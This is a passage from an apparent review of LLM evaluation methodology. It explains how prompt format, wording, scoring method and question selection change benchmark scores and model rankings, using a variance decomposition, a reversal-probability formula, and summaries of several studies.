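Some of the format changes described so far moved scores by tens of points without changing the ranking, while others changed which model came first by moving scores only a point or two. Whether two models swap places depends on the gap between their scores and on how differently they respond to the new format. A simple statistical model gives the chance of a reversal from these two quantities.

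### Splitting a score into parts

The score of model m under format f is a sum of five parts:

score = μ + a_m + b_f + c_mf + e

- μ is the average over all models and formats.
- a_m is the model effect, the distance of model m's own average from μ.
- b_f is the format effect, the amount by which format f raises or lowers the average model.
- c_mf is the model-format interaction, the extra gain or loss of this model under this format.
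- e is noise from the particular questions in the benchmark and from any randomness in the replies.

The four invented models introduced at the start ranked ABCD under Layout 1 and BADC under Layout 2. Their scores split up as follows, leaving out the noise.

| Model | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Average | Interaction with Layout 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 77.0 | +1.4 |
| B | 76 | 76 | 76.0 | −1.6 |
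| C | 71 | 64 | 67.5 | +1.9 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | −1.6 |
| *Average* | *73.0* | *69.8* | *71.4* | |

Layout 1 has a format effect of +1.6, so A's score of 80 is 71.4 + 5.6 + 1.6 + 1.4. Because there are only two layouts, the format effect and the interactions change sign for Layout 2.

To compare two models under the same format, subtract one score from the other. Both contain μ and b_f, which cancel:

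score of A − score of B = (a_A − a_B) + (c_Af − c_Bf) + noise

Model A scores one point higher than model B on average. The interactions between model and layout add three points to that lead under Layout 1, so A leads by four, and subtract three under Layout 2, so A trails by two.

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, applies the same algebra to exam marks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses it to study language models that mark learners' work. The paper separates relative error, which can reorder the pieces of work being marked, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect every piece equally and so leave the ranking unchanged.

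### The chance of a reversal

Let d be the true gap between two models, a_A − a_B, and suppose an evaluator picks one format at random. Assume that each model's interaction with that format is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between two such draws has variance s² + s² = 2s², and therefore standard deviation s√2. If there are enough questions to ignore the noise, the observed gap is normal with mean d and standard deviation s√2. The weaker model wins when the observed gap is below zero, which has probability

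P(reversal) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If the true gap d is 2 points and the standard deviation s is 3 points, then d/(s√2) is 2/4.24 = 0.47, and the chance of a reversal is about 0.32. Two evaluators who independently choose one format each would name different winners about 43% of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68). Averaging each model's score over 10 random formats divides the standard deviation by √10, which reduces the chance of a reversal to about 0.07.

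Other illustrative values show how quickly the risk falls once the gap is large compared with s:

| True gap | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24% | 41% | 44% |
| 2 points | 8% | 32% | 39% |
| 5 points | under 0.1% | 12% | 24% |
| 10 points | under 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

The formula depends on some strong assumptions. Related models may react to formats similarly, and if their interactions have a correlation of r, the variance of the gap falls to 2s²(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the chance in the main example drops from 32% to 25%. The normal distribution is also a poor fit for some of the data. In Rosenthal and colleagues' test of Roman numerals, one model's score collapsed while the other six changed little. A single s would overstate the risk for pairs among those six and understate it for any pair that includes the seventh.

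The "true" gap between two models' scores is always an average over some set of formats, so it changes if the set does.

Published estimates of s are rare. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives one for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models as agents on 89 command-line tasks. From 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses, Messing estimated the standard deviation of the interaction between model and harness at 3.5 points. At that value, a two-point gap would reverse 34% of the time. But the harnesses also differ in the tools and instructions they give the model, so 3.5 is not an estimate for format alone.

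### What error bars over questions leave out

Some leaderboards print an error bar beside each score. It usually covers only the choice of questions, though readers may take it to cover everything that could have changed the result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

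For two models tested on the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the noise cancels. If the correlation between their question scores is r, the standard error of the gap is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two models score 80 and 78 on 10,000 questions in one format, and their results on each question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the gap is 0.41 points and the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8, so the first model is clearly ahead under that format. If each model's score varies independently across formats with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lead varies with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, ten times the standard error. A 95% interval for the average lead across formats, estimated from this one format, would be about 2 ± 8.4.

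More questions would barely help. With n questions and F random formats, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

σ²/n + 2s²/F

where σ² is the variance of the difference on a single question. The number of questions appears only in the first term. With 100,000 questions, the interval over questions would shrink to ±0.25, while the interval over formats would go from ±8.4 to ±8.3.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same limit for benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, where the judge takes the place of the format. Nine judges marked the replies of 42 systems. Anand measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reliability with one judge could reach at most 0.60, however many questions it marked. The limit rose to 0.80 when the pool included only the six current judges,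 so it depends on which judges an evaluator considers acceptable. Similarly, the value of s for formats depends on which formats count as reasonable.

In Messing's study, ordinary 95% intervals became less reliable as data accumulated. Three judges, each with five wordings of the judging prompt, marked 4,676 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Messing calculated intervals from one judge and one wording at a time, and checked how often they contained the average over all fifteen combinations. With 100 pairs of replies, they contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time, because each interval had narrowed around the result of its own judge and wording.

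NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which needs wider intervals. Neither measure accounts for other prompt formats, so an evaluator could follow this advice exactly and still report a lead that depends on the format.

Prompt wording adds little variance in some set-ups. On 200 MMLU questions, Messing found that it accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy, which ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings. This share is small partly because the test was short. Noise from the questions dominates with only 200 of them, and would shrink with more. Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not ask for a letter. Many replies to it reached the length limit before giving an answer. Including it and counting those replies as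 wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

Percentages of variance can refer to different things. *Brittlebench* reports that changes to the prompt account for up to half of a model's performance variance. That figure describes how often one model's answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong. It does not measure the interaction that reorders models, because many switches offset each other in the total and others affect all models alike. *Brittlebench* also reports that a single change to the prompt, such as a typo, altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

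### Rankings over thousands of paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues measured how closely model rankings agree across a very large set of prompts, though they varied wording rather than format. They collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, each result for one model answering one question under one wording. The main experiment tested 16 open models, and a smaller one tested four OpenAI models.

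Ten of the tasks came from LMENTRY, a collection of simple language exercises such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. Fifteen came from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. After the manual check described earlier, LMENTRY tasks had an average of 240 paraphrases each, and BIG-bench Hard tasks had an average of 175. The other 14 tasks had between 7 and 12 wordings that people had written after the models were trained.

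Kendall's tau compares two rankings at a time. To compare hundreds, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W, which treats each wording as a judge that ranks the models. If m wordings rank n models, add up each model's ranks to get R_i, and let R̄ be the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking. It is near 0 if the rankings agree so little that all models have similar rank sums. For example, suppose two wordings give the ranking ABC for three models and a third gives BAC. The rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6, so W is 12 × (4 + 1 + 9)/(9 × 24) = 0.78. With hundreds of wordings, W is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings.

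| Tasks | Wordings per task | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY (10) | about 240 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard (15) | about 175 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite (14) | 7 to 12, written by people | 0.32 | 0.91 |

On the LMENTRY tasks, the ranking from one prompt wording only weakly predicts the ranking from another. The rankings agree much more on BIG-bench Hard, but W is above 0.85 on only two of the fifteen tasks.

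In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of wordings gave rankings with a negative tau. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth of eleven under another. These are extreme cases, because a task with 240 wordings has 28,680 pairs and the result concerns the worst of them. Each wording was tested on only 100 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 5 points, so chance alone could swap models with similar scores. W is more informative because it uses all the wordings, although the noise can lower it too.

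Mizrahi and colleagues also report that wording had a statistically significant effect on 21 of the 25 tasks. Their test appears to measure whether some wordings help models in general. That would be a format effect in the equation above, which cancels when models are compared, so the result is not evidence that wording reorders them.

The effect of some individual edits clearly depends on the model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the word-writing task lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. In the test of OpenAI models, changing only the punctuation reversed the ranking of two models. The prompt asked which of two words rhymes with a third. With a comma between the third word and the two options, text-davinci-003 scored 17% and text-davinci-002 scored 6%. With a hyphen instead, text-davinci-003 scored 60% and text-davinci-002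 scored 73%. Guessing would give 50%, so the scores with the comma probably reflect replies that did not answer in the expected form.

### The fragility grid

The experiments above report overall scores or rankings. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) also records whether each answer was right under every setting, so readers can see which questions produce one model's lead over another. The paper calls this record a fragility grid. It covers 12 open instruction-trained models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 3,679 four-option questions, with 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU and 679 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

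Each model answered every question under 26 configurations. Of these, 24 combined four prompts with six orders of the options and used generation scoring. The other two used cloze scoring with length normalization. The prompts included no few-shot examples, and the models always wrote their most probable reply.

The reference configuration labels the options with plain letters, keeps them in their original order and uses generation scoring. The table shows scores for half of the models under this configuration and at the extremes of the grid.

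| Model | Reference rank | Reference score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31b | 1 | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 2 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma4-26b-a4b | 3 | 82.5 | 30.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-14b | 6 | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 11 | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama3.2-3b | 12 | 54.7 | 39.5 | 60.8 |

The model with the highest reference score also has the widest range, from 31% to 89%. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the other 25 averages 0.42, so a configuration reverses about 19 of the 66 pairs of models on average. The lowest tau is −0.09, for a ranking essentially unrelated to the reference.

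Four different models come first in at least one configuration. The winner depends mainly on the prompt:

| Prompt | Labels | Last words of the prompt | Winner | Winner's score | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | A. | "Answer with the letter only:" | Gemma4-31b, all 6 orders | 87 to 89 | 158 to 206 |
| Bracketed letters | (A) | "The correct option is" | Gemma4-31b, all 6 orders | 81 to 82 | 187 to 240 |
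| Digits | 1. | "Answer (1-4):" | Qwen3-14b, all 6 orders | 60 to 63 | 91 to 292 |
| Longer instruction | A) | "Your choice:" | Gemma4-31b in 4, Qwen3-14b in 2 | 74 to 75 | 7 to 27 |
| Cloze, question only | none | "Answer:" | Llama3.3-70b | 61 | 1 |
| Cloze, with "Question:" | none | "Answer:" | Mixtral-8x7b | 61 | 3 |

Gemma4-31b and Qwen3-14b together win 24 of the 26 configurations, mostly by wide margins. The other two winners each lead by only a few questions, so which of them comes first under cloze scoring is largely chance. The more important result is that Mixtral-8x7b, eleventh under the reference, competes for first place under cloze scoring, while Gemma4-31b falls to ninth and tenth.

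Replacing plain letters with digits changes the winner from Gemma4-31b to Qwen3-14b under all six option orders. The earlier equation explains how. With the original option order, digits lower Qwen3-14b's score by 17 points and Gemma4-31b's by at least 27. The 17-point loss they share doesn't affect their ranking, but Gemma4-31b loses at least 10 points more, which exceeds its 8-point lead.

A larger gap in the reference ranking does not always protect a pair from reversal:

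| Higher model | Lower model | Reference gap | Configurations that reverse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7b | Llama3.2-3b | 8.2 points | 0 |
| Qwen3-32b | Qwen3-4b | 5.2 points | 1 |
| Gemma4-31b | Llama3.3-70b | 4.8 points | 8 |
| Qwen3-4b | Gemma4-e4b | 4.8 points | 12 |
| Gemma4-12b | Qwen3-14b | 0.1 points | 21 |

The second and fourth pairs have similar gaps but very different numbers of reversals. This may be because the two Qwen models respond similarly to formats, so their interactions largely cancel, while a Qwen and a Gemma model respond differently. Five pairs are too few to establish this.

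### Which setting does the most damage

Parupudi compared the three kinds of change by counting the questions that a model gets right under every setting of one kind, with the others held at the reference. Averaged over the models, the answers to 60% of questions stay right across all six option orders, 40% across all four prompts, and 31% across the change between generation and cloze scoring. Only 11% stay right when all three vary together. Changing the scoring method lowers the count most for nine of the 12 models, even though it has only three settings and so the fewest chances to make a right answer wrong.

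This comparison changes both the scoring and the prompt, because the cloze prompts leave out the list of options. As the Falcon results showed, removing the list can change a model's accuracy by tens of points even when the scoring stays the same. A fairer test of scoring alone would use the same prompt both times and compare the model's written reply with the probabilities it assigns to the four letters. The count also measures how many answers were lost, not whether the ranking changed. If cloze scoring lowered every model's score by the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same even if most answers were lost.

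The two cloze configurations also account for much of the range in scores, and they produced the lowest score in the grid. Parupudi accepts that readers who consider likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models would exclude them and see a smaller effect. The effect would still be substantial. Gemma4-31b scored at most 52.5% with digits in one of the option orders, so its range under generation scoring alone is at least 36 points.

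Some of that remaining range may come from the parser. Replies could be at most eight tokens long, and any reply without a readable letter or digit counted as wrong. The prompt with plain letters asks for "the letter only", but the prompt with digits makes no such request, and a model that starts with an explanation would run out of tokens before it reached the digit. The parser also converts each reply to capitals before it looks for a standalone letter, so it would record option A for "This is a hard one". Parupudi published the number of unreadable replies for each question but did not separate them from wrong answers in the analysis. Until someone does, the change of winner shows that the ranking depends on the set-up, but not that Gemma4-31b knows less when the options have digits.

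The choice of questions also affects the number of winners. In the TruthfulQA benchmark, Parupudi's software always placed the correct answer first in the original order, so A was correct for all 679 questions under the reference. Without TruthfulQA, Mixtral-8x7b wins no configuration, leaving three winners, and the lowest tau rises to 0.03. The average tau hardly changes, at 0.41.

### Are neighbouring models really tied?

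The study's boldest claim is that the models are tied on every question they answer stably, and that their order comes from the questions they are least certain about. Parupudi calls a question "robust" for a model if the model is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and "fragile" otherwise. Parupudi then compared each of the 11 pairs of neighbours in the reference ranking on only the questions that were robust for both models. Five pairs had identical results and four differed on a single question. In the other two, each model beat the other on the same number of questions. On average, fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours.

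The tie is partly built into the definition of a robust question. Such a question can separate two models only if one answers it correctly in all 26 configurations and the other gets it wrong in all 26. A model that knew nothing and guessed independently each time would be wrong all 26 times with probability (3/4)^26, or about 0.06%. Real guesses are not independent, but a model that doesn't know the answer is still likely to guess it in at least one configuration. If one model answers a question correctly in all 26 configurations and another in only seven, that is good evidence that the first model knows more, yet the question counts as fragile.

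One bad configuration can also make most of a model's correct answers fragile. Gemma4-31b answers 88.0% of the questions correctly under the reference configuration and 30.6% under its worst, so at least 65% of its correct answers are fragile, regardless of its results in the other 24 configurations. It answers only about 4% of the questions correctly in every configuration, and its comparison with Llama3.3-70b uses the 75 robust questions the two models share.

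Parupudi acknowledges that these sets are small, at 72 to 336 questions per pair, and does not claim that the models are equally capable. The reversals and the changes of winner are stronger evidence because they use all 3,679 questions. Counting how often each model is right across the grid would be a better way to compare two neighbours than discarding every question on which either ever changes its answer.

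### Why shorter benchmarks can keep the fragile questions

Running every model on every question is expensive, so many evaluators test a model on a small part of a benchmark and estimate its full score, a method called *benchmark compression*. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject and notes that on several well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions can give results close to those of the full set.

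Many of these methods choose questions with item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − h)))

where h is the question's difficulty and k its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take two models whose abilities are half a unit above and half a unit below the difficulty. If k is 0.5, they answer correctly with probabilities of 56% and 44%. If k is 4, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, so the second question says much more about which model is better.

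*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects questions by their Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about ability. Fisher information rises with discrimination and is highest when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. The model has about an even chance of getting such a question right, and a small change in the prompt is more likely to alter an answer when the model gives competing answers similar probabilities. Questions that are easy for every model are useless for ranking, but their answers are probably the most stable, so a method that drops them to save money will tend to keep the unstable ones.

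The fragility grid supports this, though only modestly. Discrimination and fragility have a correlation of 0.28, which means that one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. The 100 most discriminating questions are fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for all questions. Parupudi then repeated the ranking on shorter tests and counted how many models came first in at least one configuration:

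| Questions used | Models that come first somewhere |
|---|---|
| All 3,679 | 4 |
| 100 at random | 5.1 on average |
| 100 most discriminating | 5.7 on average, from 4 to 7 |

Most of the increase comes from having fewer questions, because chance then produces some extra winners. Choosing discriminating questions adds about half a model. This effect is also hard to measure with only 12 models, because many questions have exactly the same discrimination. Only 36 questions lie above the cut-off, so Parupudi had to fill the other 64 places at random from 102 tied questions.

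Compression methods usually do better than this in their own tests. The shortened benchmarks in *Zipbench* (2026) have rank correlations of about 0.97 to 1.00 with the full versions. But Parupudi points out that researchers validate such methods under a fixed harness, so a high correlation shows only that the short test reproduces the ranking from one configuration. A different format could still reverse that ranking.

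Choosing questions at random avoids favoring those that discriminate between models, and it loses little accuracy. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, a random tenth of the questions gave an average error of 3.2 points, against 2.7 for the paper's own method, which draws many random sets and keeps the most representative. Random sets occasionally do much worse, mainly because a set can be unusually easy or hard for all models at once. Like a format effect, that kind of error makes every score wrong but cancels when the models are compared.

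Discriminating questions also increase the real differences between models, an advantage that the count of winners does not capture. Anand compared 30 questions selected for their discrimination with three public sets. With 30 questions and one judge, two systems had to differ by 1.24 points on a five-point scale for the difference to be statistically detectable, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 points for the public sets. Yet the highest reliability one judge could reach was 0.75, within the public sets' range of 0.60 to 0.79, because the selected questions had magnified both the disagreement between judges and the differences between systems. If formats behave like judges, a compressed benchmark will reverse rankings more often only when the interaction between format and model grows faster than the gaps between models. An evaluator can check this by running the compressed benchmark under several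 formats.

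## Whether size, training and reasoning remove the effect

Most of the large spreads in the previous sections come from models that are small or a few years old. Stronger models may be less sensitive to formatting because developers train them on instructions in many layouts. They also usually reason in writing before they answer, so their answers depend less on the first token after the prompt. Finally, they answer many benchmark questions with confidence, and Ok and colleagues found that reordering options mostly changes answers when a model is nearly undecided.

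Xie, Liang and colleagues report in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that models with higher average performance varied less across 132,000 differently worded prompt variants. This is partly arithmetic, because the variance of an answer that is right with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.03 at 97%.

Other recent studies conclude that the problem persists in the strongest models. But most of these studies changed spelling or wording, and the few results for format alone are more encouraging.

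### Format alone

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied only the prompt's format (casing, separators, spacing and option numbering), much as Sclar and colleagues had. They compared two small open models with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 16.1 |
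| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, but its spread across formats was about a sixth as large, so a score near the ceiling can't explain its stability. With ten formats and 1,000 questions, chance alone can produce a spread of up to about five points, so the average spreads of the two large models may be mostly noise. On some tasks, however, their spreads reached 8 to 10 points.

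Part of the small models' larger spreads may come from the scoring method. Over all 52 tasks, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across formats was about 16 points when the model wrote its answers and the scorer required an exact match, but 1.5 points with likelihood scoring. A model that reliably replies in the requested form would look much steadier under exact-match scoring even if its knowledge were no more stable.

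*Brittlebench* includes one kind of edit that is close to pure format. It applies four groups of edits to eight benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and tests two commercial and six open models. For each group, the table shows the largest drop in points that any edit caused, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Padding (format) | Typos, split words, extra spaces (spelling) | Added context (content) | Paraphrase (wording) |
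|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end lowered the commercial models' scores by less than two points and the open models' scores by between 5 and 22. The drop of "up to ~21%" in the abstract of *Brittlebench* appears to be the padding result for Llama-3.1-8B, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. Changes to spelling lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. *Brittlebench* concludes that commercial models lose about as much as open ones, which is true for spelling but not for padding.

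Parameter count is a poor predictor of stability across prompt formats. Padding reduced Qwen3-8B's performance more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B's. When Su and colleagues changed the delimiter, neither Llama 70B nor GPT-4o was reliably more stable than Llama 8B.

### Spelling and wording

The spelling figures in the table are each model's worst result within a group of edits, and a single edit usually lowers the score by less. For example, typos lowered the MMLU score of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 2%. The group also includes edits that delete common words such as "the" and "not", or run words together, which can make a question harder for people too.

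In *Brittlebench*, a single edit changed 63% of rankings, but that figure covers only the six open models and counts even one swap between near-equals. The rank correlations better show how much the order changed. When prompts without examples were padded with quotation marks or line breaks, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.63 to 0.67, about the effect of one model moving three places. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, closer to the effect of a single swap of neighbours. Padding therefore reordered the open models more than those edits did, though it affected the commercial models least.

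Rewording a benchmark can greatly lower scores without reordering the models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite three benchmarks, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by rearranging sentences while keeping the words. They tested 23 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Two of the benchmarks were SQuAD, which asks for answers from Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA, which asks open questions about clinical cases and gives marks out of 50.

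| Benchmark | Change | Average drop | Tau | Pairs swapped, of 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | synonyms | 7.7 | 0.98 | about 3 |
| MMLU | sentence structure | 1.6 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| SQuAD | synonyms | 3.4 | 0.93 | about 9 |
| SQuAD | sentence structure | 2.7 | 0.87 | about 16 |
| AMEGA | synonyms | 1.3 | 0.89 | about 14 |
| AMEGA | sentence structure | 0.5 | 0.87 | about 16 |

Scores fell most on MMLU, but the ranking stayed almost unchanged because all 18 models that originally scored above 60 lost similar amounts, between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Scores fell less on SQuAD and AMEGA, but more models swapped places. Chance probably explains some of those swaps, since the SQuAD test used 1,000 questions and AMEGA has 135, compared with more than 14,000 for MMLU.

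Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop) but fewer on the other two benchmarks. Much of the MMLU correlation comes from the smallest models, two of which scored no better than guessing and so had little to lose. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points, the same as GPT-OSS-120b, a model thirty times its size.

Some of the MMLU drop also comes from changes in content. In the paper's example, the correct option in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too. Such changes may be why paraphrases lower most models' scores so much less in *Brittlebench*.

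### Why a better model can look more brittle

*Brittlebench* also reports a brittleness score for each model, the share of the variance in its results that comes from changing the prompt. It records each answer as 1 or 0 and splits the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part is the variance that comes from the prompt. If a model gets a question right under a fraction p of the prompts, the variance within that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the prompt makes no difference.

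On a set of ten questions, a model might always get six right and two wrong, and get the other two right under half of the prompts. Its average is then 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance within questions averages (2 × 0.25)/10 = 0.05, so the brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or 24%. A better model might always get eight right and get the other two right under half of the prompts. Its total variance is lower, at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its brittleness score is higher, at 56%, although the prompt affects the same number of answers.

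The score can't show whether stronger models are steadier, because it divides by a total that shrinks as accuracy nears 100%. The measured scores are roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, since each model answered each prompt only once and any randomness in its replies counts as an effect of the prompt.

### Written reasoning

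The evidence suggests that reasoning does not protect models from the effects of misspelling, though it could reduce the influence of layout by letting them first restate the question in their own words. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled one word in ten, either by substituting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and on. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

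| Model | Correct spelling | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

Reasoning made the losses larger. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 led GPT-4o by 2.7 points on correctly spelled questions but trailed it by 4.0 points on questions with wrong-key typos.

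Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to tokenization, because a misspelled word breaks into rare fragments. Fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the prompt but keep its words intact, barely affected the open models. Tokenization doesn't explain why reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the failures involved numbers. A typo that turns 48 into 84 changes the problem, and reasoning can't recover the original.

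*Brittlebench* found that reasoning step by step slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

The earlier study of spaces before the answer, which tested format alone, had a more favourable result. Reasoning nearly removed the effect, probably because the space mainly affects the next token, and a model that reasons first writes its answer much later. But the test was narrow and did not cover option labels or the delimiters between examples.

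### Models within a point of each other

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested much newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

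| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| *Average* | *96.9* | *85.8* |

Format may explain little of the fall from 97% to 86%. A model that gets 96.9% of unrelated questions right will get four in a row right only 88% of the time (0.969⁴), and the stricter test also requires it to repeat each answer. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The prompt was identical each time, so format cannot explain that half.

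The other half came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. Here the variants could matter, but they changed more than format. They renamed people and objects, reordered clauses or altered the picture, and the correct answer could change too. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder. Format's share of the shortfall is therefore at most about half on average, and could be close to zero.

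The selection of questions also exaggerates the failures, because the test includes only variants that at least one of seven earlier models failed at least once.

More reasoning made some models more consistent. Kelly and colleagues found that raising the effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score for 16 right answers from 63.1% to 80.5%. Almost all of the gain came from mathematical and rule-following questions, where the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions about images, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from the extra effort, so the setting also affects the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model uses its highest setting, and Gemini 4 Neon leads when all use the low setting.

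Tiny effects can reorder the models at the top of this table. The first four score within a point of each other on a single try, and one point is between five and six questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, which ranks just below the five models shown, scores half a point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try but 1.4 points lower when all 16 answers must be right.

A smaller format effect makes the ranking more reliable only if the gaps between models shrink more slowly than the effect does. By the reversal formula, a 3-point gap reverses 24% of the time if the model-format interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points. A sixfold drop in the standard deviation, to half a point, leaves that rate unchanged if the gap also shrinks to half a point.

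Small drops in score can change the ranking. Kostić and colleagues scored SQuAD answers partly by how close they were in meaning to the correct answer. By that measure, GPT-4.1-Nano led Gemma-3-27B by 94.1 to 94.0. In the synonym test, GPT-4.1-Nano lost 2.1 points and Gemma lost 1.5, which put Gemma half a point ahead. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th place to 12th.

### Training models to ignore the format

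Training a model on the same question in many formats has done little to reduce its sensitivity to separators and spacing. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on examples in varied formats. Accuracy rose, but the spread across formats fell significantly for only one model, rose for another and did not clearly change for the other six. Su and colleagues trained with random delimiters and did not reduce the spread either.

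Liu, Zheng and colleagues had more success with a different kind of change in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026). They rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions, then measured how many questions a model could answer in at least one of the four forms and how many in all four.

| Model and extra training | At least one form | All four forms | Ratio |
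|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, none | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8% |
| GLM4-9B, multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8% |
| GLM4-9B, 30% of questions in all forms | 90.4 | 17.0 | 18.8% |
| GLM4-9B, every question in all forms | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3% |
| GLM4-32B, none | 89.9 | 26.0 | 28.9% |
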